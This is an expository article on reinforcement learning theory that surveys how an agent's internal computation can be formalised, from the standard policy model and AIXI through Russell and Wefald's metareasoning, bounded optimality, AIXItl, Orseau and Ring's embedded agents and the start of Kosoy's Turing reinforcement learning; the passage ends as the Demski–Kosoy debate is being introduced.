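# Formalising an agent's internal computation as part of its policy in reinforcement learning theory

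## The standard model of an agent and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment, guided by a numerical reward. Theorists describe every such agent, whether a robot, a Go program or a bird choosing between levers, by its policy, a rule that gives the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. This description leaves out the computation that produces the action and the time it takes. The omission makes the mathematics far easier and usually does little harm, but it matters when choosing an action takes a lot of time or resources compared with carrying it out. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried several ways of including the computation, and they disagree about whether it belongs in the policy.

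### Actions, percepts and rewards

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard theory with few assumptions about the world. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the list of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

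A *policy* $\pi$ gives a probability for each action after each history,

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}),$$

and so fixes how the agent behaves in every situation it could ever meet. An *environment* $\nu$ is the counterpart on the other side. It gives a probability for each percept, once the agent has acted:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t).$$

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer for a newer theory of learning agents, illustrates the environment and the policy with a bird and three levers, each of which releases seeds with its own fixed probability. The levers are the environment. "Always step on lever 3" is a policy, though probably a bad one. Another policy is "start with lever 1 or 2 at random, then step on the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and on a random one otherwise".

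An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, which would make policies impossible to compare. *Discounting* solves this by giving later rewards less weight. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some number $\gamma$ below 1; with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 44 steps already hold 99% of the total weight. The *discounted utility* of a policy, which Leike calls its value, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k .$$

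The value of a policy after a given history is the average reward the agent can expect from then on, with nearer rewards weighted more heavily. An optimal policy attains the highest possible value after every history. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a deterministic optimal policy always exists.

In general the environment may respond to the whole history. Much of the literature assumes something simpler, a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which

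$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}\,a_t),$$

so that the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. That observation then holds everything relevant about the past, and the field calls it the state. Most Atari games qualify once one merges four successive frames into a single observation.

All this presupposes an environment, and a learning agent does not know which one it is in. The Bayesian remedy is a *prior*, a weight $w(\nu)$ for each environment in some class $\mathcal{M}$, with weights that sum to 1. Averaging the environments by these weights produces a single new environment, the Bayes mixture:

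$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

Here $\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$ is the probability of the percepts so far, given the actions. A *Bayes-optimal* policy is one that is optimal in the mixture,

$$\pi^*_{\xi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

which means that it does best on average over the environments the prior allows. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule shifts the weights.

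*Regret* puts a number on what ignorance costs. Write $\mu$ for the true environment. Over $m$ steps the regret is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big],$$

the reward the agent forgoes by not following the best policy for the environment it is actually in. (The infra-Bayesian primer discounts the rewards here too.) A class of environments counts as learnable if some policy keeps its regret growing more slowly than $m$ in every one of them.

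Two small environments, which both works take from Marcus Hutter, show how these definitions fit together. In the first, going left leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever, and going right leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. The second swaps the directions. If the prior gives the first environment weight 0.4 and the second 0.6, the Bayes-optimal policy goes right and has value 0.6. If the first environment is the true one, this policy's regret after $m$ steps is $m$, and no later action can reduce it because the agent cannot leave hell. Such a state is called a trap, and a class containing both environments is not learnable.

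### AIXI, the ideal agent

Someone still has to choose the prior. The most ambitious choice gives some weight to every computable environment and more to the simple ones. Defining "simple" precisely takes a little computability theory.

A *universal Turing machine* $U$ is a computer that can imitate every other computer: for each machine $T$ there is a program $p$ such that $U(p,x) = T(x)$ for every input $x$. The *description complexity* of a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is

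$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

the length of the shortest program that prints the string and halts. A million zeros have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million. Note that only length counts here. A short program that grinds away for a century makes its output exactly as simple as an equally short program that finishes at once.

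The *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff, turns this into probabilities:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The universal prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that a universal machine $U$ prints something starting with $x$ when coin flips supply the program. For environments, this amounts to giving each environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description, so ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. The prior depends on the choice of $U$, but *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that the priors from different machines differ only by a multiplicative constant.

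AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter constructs it by replacing the unknown true distribution in ordinary decision theory with Solomonoff's universal distribution, and he argues that the result is the most intelligent agent possible. Leike's results make that claim hard to accept without qualification, because AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine. That choice matters little for prediction but can be disastrous for action. For any computable policy, some choice of machine gives a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI sticks to that policy as long as it keeps earning some reward.

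AIXI is also incomputable, so it cannot be built. Leike proves this by assuming that some program computes AIXI's policy and constructing an environment that penalises following it. The environment gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. Since AIXI's policy is computable by assumption, so is this environment, and it therefore has some positive weight $w$ in the prior. AIXI follows its own policy there and earns 0 at every step, so the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below $w$. But the environment has assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight is still at least $w$, and deviating in it earns 1 at every later step. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at least $w$, which is more than continuing. Since AIXI maximises expected value, it would have to deviate from its own policy.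 This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

Approximation helps only in a weak sense. One can estimate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but there is no way to tell how close it is. Similarly, a program for a near-optimal version of AIXI can output provisional choices that eventually settle on a good action, but one can't tell when they have settled.

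The best policy can be hard to compute even with a much smaller prior than AIXI's. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme is the subject of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), puts computational limits first among the problems with AIXI. Restricting the Solomonoff prior to programs that run quickly typically yields an agent that is computable but still far too slow to be practical. For priors over MDPs with few states, some algorithms approach Bayes-optimality in a reasonable time, but only if the world has no traps. If traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard (no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists), and this holds with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

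### Two programs, one agent

None of the definitions above includes computing time. The probability of a history is a product of alternating terms, $\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$ from the agent and $\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$ from the environment, and value and regret are both averages over histories. The agent therefore enters only through the probabilities $\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$. If one chess program looks up its moves in a huge table and another finds the same moves by searching for a week, these probabilities are the same for both. Their value and regret are then the same too, and the theory treats them as one agent. Leike writes that "usually we do not distinguish between agent and policy".

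The distinction is old. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* separates the agent function, which maps sequences of percepts to actions, from the agent program, which generates those actions on some machine. It also defends starting from the function, because what an agent does matters first. A theory that starts there can treat planning and reasoning as means to good action and allow for systems that act well without either. Leike sets computational constraints aside for a different reason, which is to isolate the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Both reasons are good, and a theory of bounded optimality, which looks for the best program on a given machine, can still start with the agent function and add the program afterwards.

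A second reason the standard model leaves out computation is that it places the agent outside the environment. The agent affects the world only through its actions, and the world affects the agent only through percepts. Leike considers this accurate for an algorithm playing chess or Go but often false elsewhere, since real agents are part of the environment, which does their computing. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise theories that separate the policy from the world, and they model agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They are mainly concerned with other agents, which form beliefs about the agent being modelled. But separating the policy from the world also means that its computation uses none of the world's time or electricity.

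More recent work explicitly adds computation time back to the model. *Looped Actor* (2026) treats the policy and the Turing machine that implements it as separate objects and counts each transition of the machine as runtime. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups policies into classes by how much computation time they may use.

### The program-guessing game

A small game illustrates the problem. The agent sees the text of a program that is certain to print either 0 or 1, and it may answer 0, answer 1, or decline to answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns 0.6. Running the program takes one step, and each step multiplies later reward by 0.9. The game gives only one reward, so the normalising factor is unnecessary, and without it a reward at the first step counts in full.

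In the standard theory, the solution can be written in one line. Let $\text{out}(p)$ be the bit that program $p$ prints, and set $\pi^*(p) = \text{out}(p)$. This function maps what the agent has seen to what it does, so it is a policy and one of the candidates for the best policy. It always gives the right answer immediately, so it earns a reward of 1.

An agent that must run the program to learn the answer responds one step later and earns $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. An agent that cannot run it, and to which both answers look equally likely, would earn 0.5 on average by guessing, so it does best to decline and take 0.6. A program that took four steps would still be worth running, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, but with five steps the reward falls to 0.59 and declining is better. If the program takes one step, an agent already more than 90% sure of the answer should guess without running it. All of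 this behaviour is reasonable, but the standard theory rates it as suboptimal.

Adding a Bayesian prior over environments does not solve the problem here, because the agent already knows the environment. The rules of the game are fixed, and the agent can read the program, whose text determines what it prints. A hypothesis on which the same program prints the other bit therefore describes an impossible world. The agent is uncertain only about the result of a calculation, and a Bayesian with unlimited computing power would not have that uncertainty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that predicting the effects of actions can take extensive computation even in an environment with a short description.

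Adding an action to the environment that runs a computation does not help either. The optimal policy never takes this action, because the policy can already depend on the computation's result and the action uses up a time step.

The problem is worst for regret. Suppose the game repeats with a new program each round, and discounting restarts each round. The agent that runs every program falls 0.1 further behind the ideal each time, so its regret after $m$ rounds is $0.1m$. Its regret therefore grows linearly, like that of the agent stuck in hell, even though no agent that has to compute its answers may be able to do better.

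When an agent runs a program to compute an answer, it is unclear whether the run is part of its policy. The run looks like an action because the agent could have chosen not to run the program. But the run changes nothing outside the agent except the time at which the answer arrives, and a standard policy would record only the wait and the answer. One way to represent the run without treating it as an event in the outside world is to give the agent an internal interface, a separate channel to a computer it can query.

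The other question is whether a theory should penalise the run, and if so where. In the game, the only penalty comes from discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. A theorist could also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, give less prior weight to hypotheses that take long to compute, or penalise slow policies directly when choosing between them. Or they could add nothing, on the grounds that discounting already accounts for the delay. The choice affects what the agent does. With a penalty of 0.1 on top of the discount, running the program earns 0.8 and is still the best option. With any penalty above 0.3, the agent stops running programs and declines every time.

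## Choosing computations and choosing programs, 1989 to 2018

One way to bring thinking back into the theory is to treat each computation as something the agent can choose to do. The agent should run a program, or look one move further ahead, when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time taken. Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966 had already measured the value of evidence by how much it improves a decision. In 1968 J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good separately applied the idea to computation, Good as a way to control search in chess. Two decades later Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists at Berkeley, developed it into a working method in a series of papers that includes *Principles of Metareasoning* (1989).

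### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Russell and Wefald divide an agent's actions into external ones, which change the world, and computations, which change the agent's internal state and otherwise only use up time. At every moment some external action $\alpha$ looks best, and the agent would take it if it had to act now. A computation $S$ helps if it leads the agent to a better action, $\alpha_S$. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a set of notes on Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the *value of computation* in this form:

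$$V(S) = \underbrace{U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)}_{\text{benefit}} - \underbrace{TC(|S|)}_{\text{cost of time}} .$$

Here $U$ is the utility of an action apart from any delay, $|S|$ is the duration of the computation, and $TC$ is the time cost, the utility lost to a delay of that length. The last term relies on the assumption that this loss is the same whichever action follows the delay.

The agent has to decide on $S$ before it knows the result, so it needs an expected value. Suppose the best action so far has an estimated value of $u$, and the computation can only change the estimate for one rival action. If the rival's new estimate $x$ has probability density $p(x)$, the expected benefit is

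$$\int_{u}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-u)\,dx .$$

Only results that put the rival ahead contribute to the integral, so a computation that cannot change the agent's choice has no value, however much the agent learns from it. For example, a chess player with one legal move should move without thinking.

In the program-guessing game, the default action is to decline, for 0.6. Running the program raises the reward to 1, a benefit of 0.4, and one step of delay takes 0.1 off that reward, so the run has a value of 0.3. If the agent already gives one answer a probability $q$ above 0.6, its default is to guess, and the value of running falls to $0.9 - q$, which reaches zero at the 90% threshold found earlier. (The game strains the assumption about delay, because under discounting a step costs 0.1 if the agent then answers correctly but only 0.06 if it declines.)

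*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a 1990 paper that went online much later, describes the resulting stopping rule. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

Applying this rule exactly would mean considering every sequence of computations that might follow $S$. Russell and Wefald avoid this with two simplifications. Their agent is *meta-greedy*, meaning it compares single computations without planning several ahead. It also makes the *single-step assumption*, valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

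This can go wrong when a program takes several steps. Suppose the program in the game needs four steps and the agent decides before each one whether to continue. The whole run is still worthwhile, at about 0.66 against 0.6 for declining at once. But the first step reveals nothing on its own, and an agent that had to act after it could only decline, for $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. The step therefore has a value of $0.54 - 0.6 = -0.06$, so the agent never starts the program. Counting the run as a single four-step computation repairs this case, but somebody has to know in advance how to divide up the work. Russell and Wefald themselves call the assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*.

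Even so, their program soundly beat alpha-beta search at Othello. Alpha-beta, the standard method, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Russell then let the program examine the replies to a move one at a time instead of all together. Against alpha-beta searching six moves deep, the new version won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to show much about playing strength, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined. However, the count excludes the time the program spends deciding which positions to examine.

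### Thinking as a Markov decision process

The natural way to drop the single-step assumption is to treat deliberation as a sequential decision problem of its own. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, do this with the ordinary machinery of MDPs. They start from random variables $U_1, \dots, U_k$, the utilities of the external actions, and a set of further random variables, one for each computation, whose values are the results. A state $s$ is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can perform another computation, which costs $c$, or stop, which the paper writes as $\bot$. Stopping gives the reward

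$$\max_i \mu_i(s), \qquad \mu_i(s) = \mathbb{E}[U_i \mid \text{results in } s],$$

the expected utility of whichever action now looks best. If a policy performs $N$ computations before it stops in state $S_N$, its value is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\big].$$

Since the results of computations matter only through their effect on the agent's beliefs, later definitions, such as the one in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), treat those beliefs as the states. The definition of the value of computation changes accordingly. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), it is the expected improvement from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the total penalty for all the computations performed.

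In the guessing game, the agent begins with expected utilities of 0.5 for each answer and 0.6 for declining. With a fixed penalty of $c = 0.1$ per step, stopping at once gives 0.6, while running a one-step program and then stopping gives $-0.1 + 1 = 0.9$. A fixed penalty and a discount agree here but differ on longer runs. Under the fixed penalty, a four-step program yields $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, no better than declining.

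This model can represent the uncertainty that the standard theory could not. It treats the program's output as a random variable, and the agent gives each bit probability ½ even though the program's text determines the output. But the model requires a joint distribution of results and utilities, which Hay and colleagues take as given. Their agent is uncertain only about the computations on its list and reasons perfectly about everything else.

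The payoff is a set of theorems about when to stop. The optimal policy's expected number of computations satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\Big).$$

The bracket is the value of perfect information, the most that any amount of computation could add. An optimal policy cannot lose more than this to computation on average, because stopping immediately would then be better. In the game, the expected number of computations is therefore at most $(1 - 0.6)/0.1 = 4$. The bound also implies that the optimal policy stops with probability one.

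An average of four still allows a very long run. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action as often as it likes. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the odds on the better rate are $2^{s-f}$, which depend only on the difference $s-f$. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy continues whenever this difference is $-1$, 0 or 1. Successes and failures can alternate for any length of time, so no fixed number of simulations is sure to be enough, although long runs are exponentially unlikely. Hay and colleagues introduce the case by saying that an optimal policy may "compute forever", but their own theorem shows that this is an overstatement.

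They also show that an agent making the single-step assumption can stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever it would continue, the optimal policy would too. If the agent would stop in its present state and in every state that further computation could reach, then stopping is optimal. A three-step program in the game does not meet this condition, because the agent stops at the beginning but would continue if it were one step from the end.

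These results let Hay and colleagues bound the number of simulations in some problems. Suppose the agent knows that one action succeeds with probability $\lambda$ and considers every success probability equally likely for the other. The optimal policy then performs at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations, or at most 22 when $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $c = 0.01$.

Computations resemble ordinary actions less than one might expect. In a bandit problem, the standard model of trying out levers with unknown payoffs, pulling a bad lever lowers the agent's reward, whereas simulating a bad move lowers it no more than simulating a good one. Bandit problems also have no point at which the agent stops experimenting and acts. In the usual discounted bandit problem with independent levers, each lever can be given a score that depends only on its own record, and the agent does best by always pulling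 the lever with the highest score. No such scores exist for computations. In one example, the first action is worth $-1.5$ or $1.5$ and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal odds, and a third has a known value. The agent can find out the value of the first or the second, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from its reward. If the third action is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first, because learning about the second could not change its choice. If the third is worth 1, the agent should investigate the second, which gains 0.375 before that deduction, while investigating the first gains only 0.25.

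The difference matters in practice because the Go programs of the time chose their simulations with UCT, a method from bandit theory. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, a program that chose its first-level simulations by their estimated value won 64% of its games against UCT. Its advantage was smaller with very few or very many simulations.

The same trade-off between quality and computation has since spread well beyond games. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) trace it through models of human planning and memory to the training of language models. In that last area, De Sabbata and colleagues reward a chain of reasoning for making the right answer more likely and subtract a penalty proportional to its length.

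### Deciding what to compute is a computation too

Working out the value of a computation also takes time. Russell admits that his formula for Othello "is not that easy to evaluate on the fly", and his program relies on approximations and precomputed tables. The general problem is harder, and in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove hardness results for three settings that most real metareasoning systems would have to include.

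Suppose an agent in the guessing game needs four steps to work out that a one-step run is worthwhile. After all five steps it earns $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, less than if it had declined without deliberating. It could first decide whether to spend the four steps, but that decision also takes time, and so does deciding whether to make it. Adding another level never ends this series, which is called the *regress* of metareasoning.

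The philosopher Thorstad (2022) describes two established replies in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. One weakens the standards of rationality, and the other judges behaviour by whether the deliberation that produced it was rational. The second still needs a standard for deliberation, and if that standard is "the best possible series of computations", the regress returns.

### Bounded optimality

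Russell and Devika Subramanian end the series by shifting optimisation to the agent's program. The program produces both the agent's actions and its computations, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* states that "it is over programs that designers have control". So the designer should fix a machine and look for the best program that runs on it.

The definitions need some care about time. An *agent function* $f$ is in effect a deterministic policy. An *agent program* $l$ belongs to the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that a given machine $M$ can run. In every time step, $M$ takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action:

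$$M(l, i_t, o_t) = (i_{t+1}, a_t).$$

If the program has not finished thinking, the action is simply to do nothing. Running $l$ on $M$ thus produces an agent function, $Agent(l,M)$, in which every pause for thought appears as inaction. The *feasible set* contains all the functions that some program can produce in this way:

$$Feasible(M) = \{ f \mid f = Agent(l,M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \}.$$

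Feasibility is a much stronger condition than computability. A program that searches every line of play to the end of a chess game would eventually find the best move in any position, so the function from positions to best moves is computable. In a tournament, however, the same program would lose on time before making a move.

A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions. A *bounded-optimal* agent has the best program for its machine,

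$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of what the program does on $M$, averaged over a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments with known probabilities. Such a program always exists if the machine is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds $2^{26}$ bits and therefore at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, and one or more of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, gives this as his reason for the definition: he wanted the problem to have a solution by construction.

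The regress stops because the agent no longer has to justify its own thinking. Its program may estimate the value of each computation, follow a crude rule or never deliberate at all, and is judged only by the resulting behaviour. The theory doesn't need a computation penalty, because a slow program acts late and its score already reflects any harm the delay does in that environment. The designer now has the difficult task of finding $l_{\text{opt}}$ among an astronomical number of candidates.

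Bounded optimality is informative only when the environments are too varied for the machine to store all the answers. If the guessing game always presents the same program, the best agent program has the right bit written into it and answers at once. The computing is then done when the designer selects the best program, just as it was done in selecting the optimal policy in the standard theory. With enough variety, the best agent program might instead store the most common answers, run the programs that finish quickly, and decline the rest.

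### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian find $l_{\text{opt}}$ in one simple environment, where a machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine earns 1 for a correct bin, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount in between for rejecting the letter. It must finish before the next letter arrives. Its programs are sequences of recognition procedures, such as neural networks. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the probability that it names the correct bin. When time runs out, the machine uses the result of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

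For example, three procedures might take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value by 0.05, the best program runs the 7-second procedure, which has the highest quality minus time penalty, $0.7 - 0.35 = 0.35$.

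Usually the arrival time is uncertain, and then a sequence can be worth more than any single procedure. Let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the next letter has arrived by time $t$, let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$-th of $m$ procedures finishes, and let $Q_i$ be the best quality completed by then. The value of the sequence is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\big]\,Q_i ,$$

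with $P_d(T_{m+1})$ set to 1. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, running all three procedures in order yields $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The third procedure adds nothing, because it would finish after 14 seconds. Running only the 5-second procedure also gives 0.25, so in this case the quick first guess gains exactly as much as it loses by delaying the better one.

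In a larger simulation by Russell and Subramanian, sequences of networks do earn more than single networks. The simulation uses 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and a network that runs for $t$ seconds has an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. Russell and Subramanian compute the best sequence by dynamic programming. At the most profitable speed, about six letters a minute, it earns roughly 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. When arrival times become more irregular, the single network does worse, while the sequence does about as well as before.

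Exact results like this depend on every detail of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, on the model of the analysis of algorithms, which ignores constant factors in speed. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the worst score of program $l$ in environments of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times faster than $M$. Then $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

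$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

In other words, a program passes if it needs only a faster machine to match any rival on hard enough problems.

The looser standard allows a universal program, which works for any deadline. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three mail procedures, it runs the 2-second one twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The sequence designed for the uniform deadline, running on the original machine, reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. The universal program is ahead at every moment, even though it has no information about when the letter will come.

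A separate algorithm, outside the agent's program, does all the learning. It trains the networks and estimates their accuracy, and the designer then arranges them in a sequence. If each network is within $\epsilon$ of the best for its running time, and each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the true accuracy, the finished program falls short of $l_{\text{opt}}$ by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. This guarantee applies to the finished program and does not cover regret, which measures what the agent loses while it learns. The definition allows programs that learn as they run, but Russell and Subramanian leave such agents as an open question and expect that a small one would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete.

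### AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter follows AIXI with a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which chooses among programs at most $l$ bits long and gives each at most $t$ steps of computation per cycle of action and percept.

In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. A useless program could win by overestimating its reward, so AIXI*tl* begins by searching all proofs up to some fixed length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their value. Hutter shows that the result is at least as good, by this measure, as every program within the same limits that has such a proof. The search excludes good programs that have no short proof.

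AIXI*tl* is computable but far too slow to use in practice. It searches for proofs once and then runs the competing programs in every cycle. There are about $2^l$ bit strings of length up to $l$, so running each for $t$ steps takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Even $l = 100$, which is too short for most useful programs, would require about $10^{30}$ runs per action.

AIXI*tl* also exceeds the time limit it imposes on its candidates. A machine fast enough to run it could give all $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to one well-chosen program, which might do far better. For a fixed $l$, the factor $2^l$ is a constant, so a comparison that ignores constant factors would ignore it, but Russell and Subramanian add the condition that the factor must not be enormous.

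Unlike the mail sorter, AIXI*tl* faces no cost for delay inside a cycle, because the environment waits for its action. If $t$ is large enough to run the program in the guessing game, a suitable candidate can answer correctly in the first cycle and earn the full 1. The bound $t$ rations computation without putting a price on it. (The speed prior, another response to Solomonoff's incomputable prior, instead gives slow hypotheses less weight.)

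### An agent that the world computes

In bounded optimality and AIXI*tl*, the agent's machine is still outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it and the agent cannot build a better one. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removed this separation in two steps.

First they put the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that it will actually have, which may differ. A programmer might have installed an update, or an accident might have wiped the memory. An outside machine of unlimited power still runs the code at this stage. In the second step they remove that machine too, and the environment itself runs the agent. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's bits at time $t$ and $\rho$ a model of how the world develops. The best agent is then

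$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad
V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $u$ gives the utility of a history and $\gamma_t$ the weight of each time step.

The symbol $\pi$ now stands for a string of bits rather than a policy in the usual sense, and $\rho$ determines what happens to that string. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ limits the first string to $\tilde l$ bits, since otherwise the best one might be infinitely long, but later strings can be longer. No time limit is necessary, because the world determines how much computation the agent gets.

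Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The designer sets the cells in one small square, and the utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in it, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart. The best initial setting is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and to survive long the agent may have to detect and avoid these patterns. The agent's calculations are changes in cells, like every other event on the grid, so if it calculates for too long, a moving pattern hits it before it can respond.

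On this view, running the program in the guessing game is an ordinary physical event and needs no separate entry in the policy or the reward. But the theory then has no way to represent the run as a decision. Orseau and Ring accept that the only real choice is the programmers' choice of $\pi_1$, and that the boundary between agent and world may soon disappear. They concede that for narrow applications this is a step back from bounded optimality, because it hides the exchange of actions and percepts. They also say we know far too little about $\rho$, the universe we live in, to solve the equation.

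Learning is affected most, because an environment that contains the agent's code can respond to the code itself, whatever the agent does. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No change in behaviour would help that agent, so no agent can do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. To guarantee low regret, a theory has to restrict how the environment may react to the agent's code, as well as rule out traps.

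## An agent connected to a computer: Turing reinforcement learning, 2019

Orseau and Ring made the agent's calculations part of the world, but had no way to describe a calculation as something the agent decides to do. In September 2019, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a more modest change. Her agent stays outside its environment, as in the standard theory, but it has a computer and chooses which programs to run on it. The sketch came out of an argument about whether a theory of learning agents needs logic.

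### Learning before looking

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened the argument with the post *Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?* (2019). Kosoy had told him that one can judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts percepts, without using logic. Demski asked why an agent should predict percepts at all, since only reward matters in the end and a learner can judge strategies directly by the reward they earn, as model-free reinforcement learning does.

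But prediction clearly helps, because an agent can learn a lot about the world by watching it before acting. The agent gets plenty of feedback on its predictions even when feedback on its strategies is scarce, so getting better at predicting is an easy way to get better at acting. Demski thinks reasoning can help in the same way. An agent could practise on mathematical puzzles it sets itself and be better prepared for situations it has never observed.

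In one of Demski's examples, once an agent understands the rules of chess, its progress should depend much more on how long it thinks than on how many real games it plays. If an agent picked up chess quickly, Demski would suspect that it had learned from imagined games. Kosoy objected that without some training, an agent could never find out the rules. Demski agreed, but he had in mind enough training to learn the rules and too little to learn to play well. He also wanted the agent to find the useful practice games itself, because a designer who supplies them has already done part of the reasoning.

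Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble expressing any of this. An hour of silent thought appears in the history only as an hour of waiting. The Bayes-optimal policy already takes account of everything that follows from the rules of chess, so it gains nothing from practice. Describing an agent that has practised as one that starts with a better prior over strategies doesn't explain how it acquired that prior. Demski admitted that he had no precise conjecture to offer instead.

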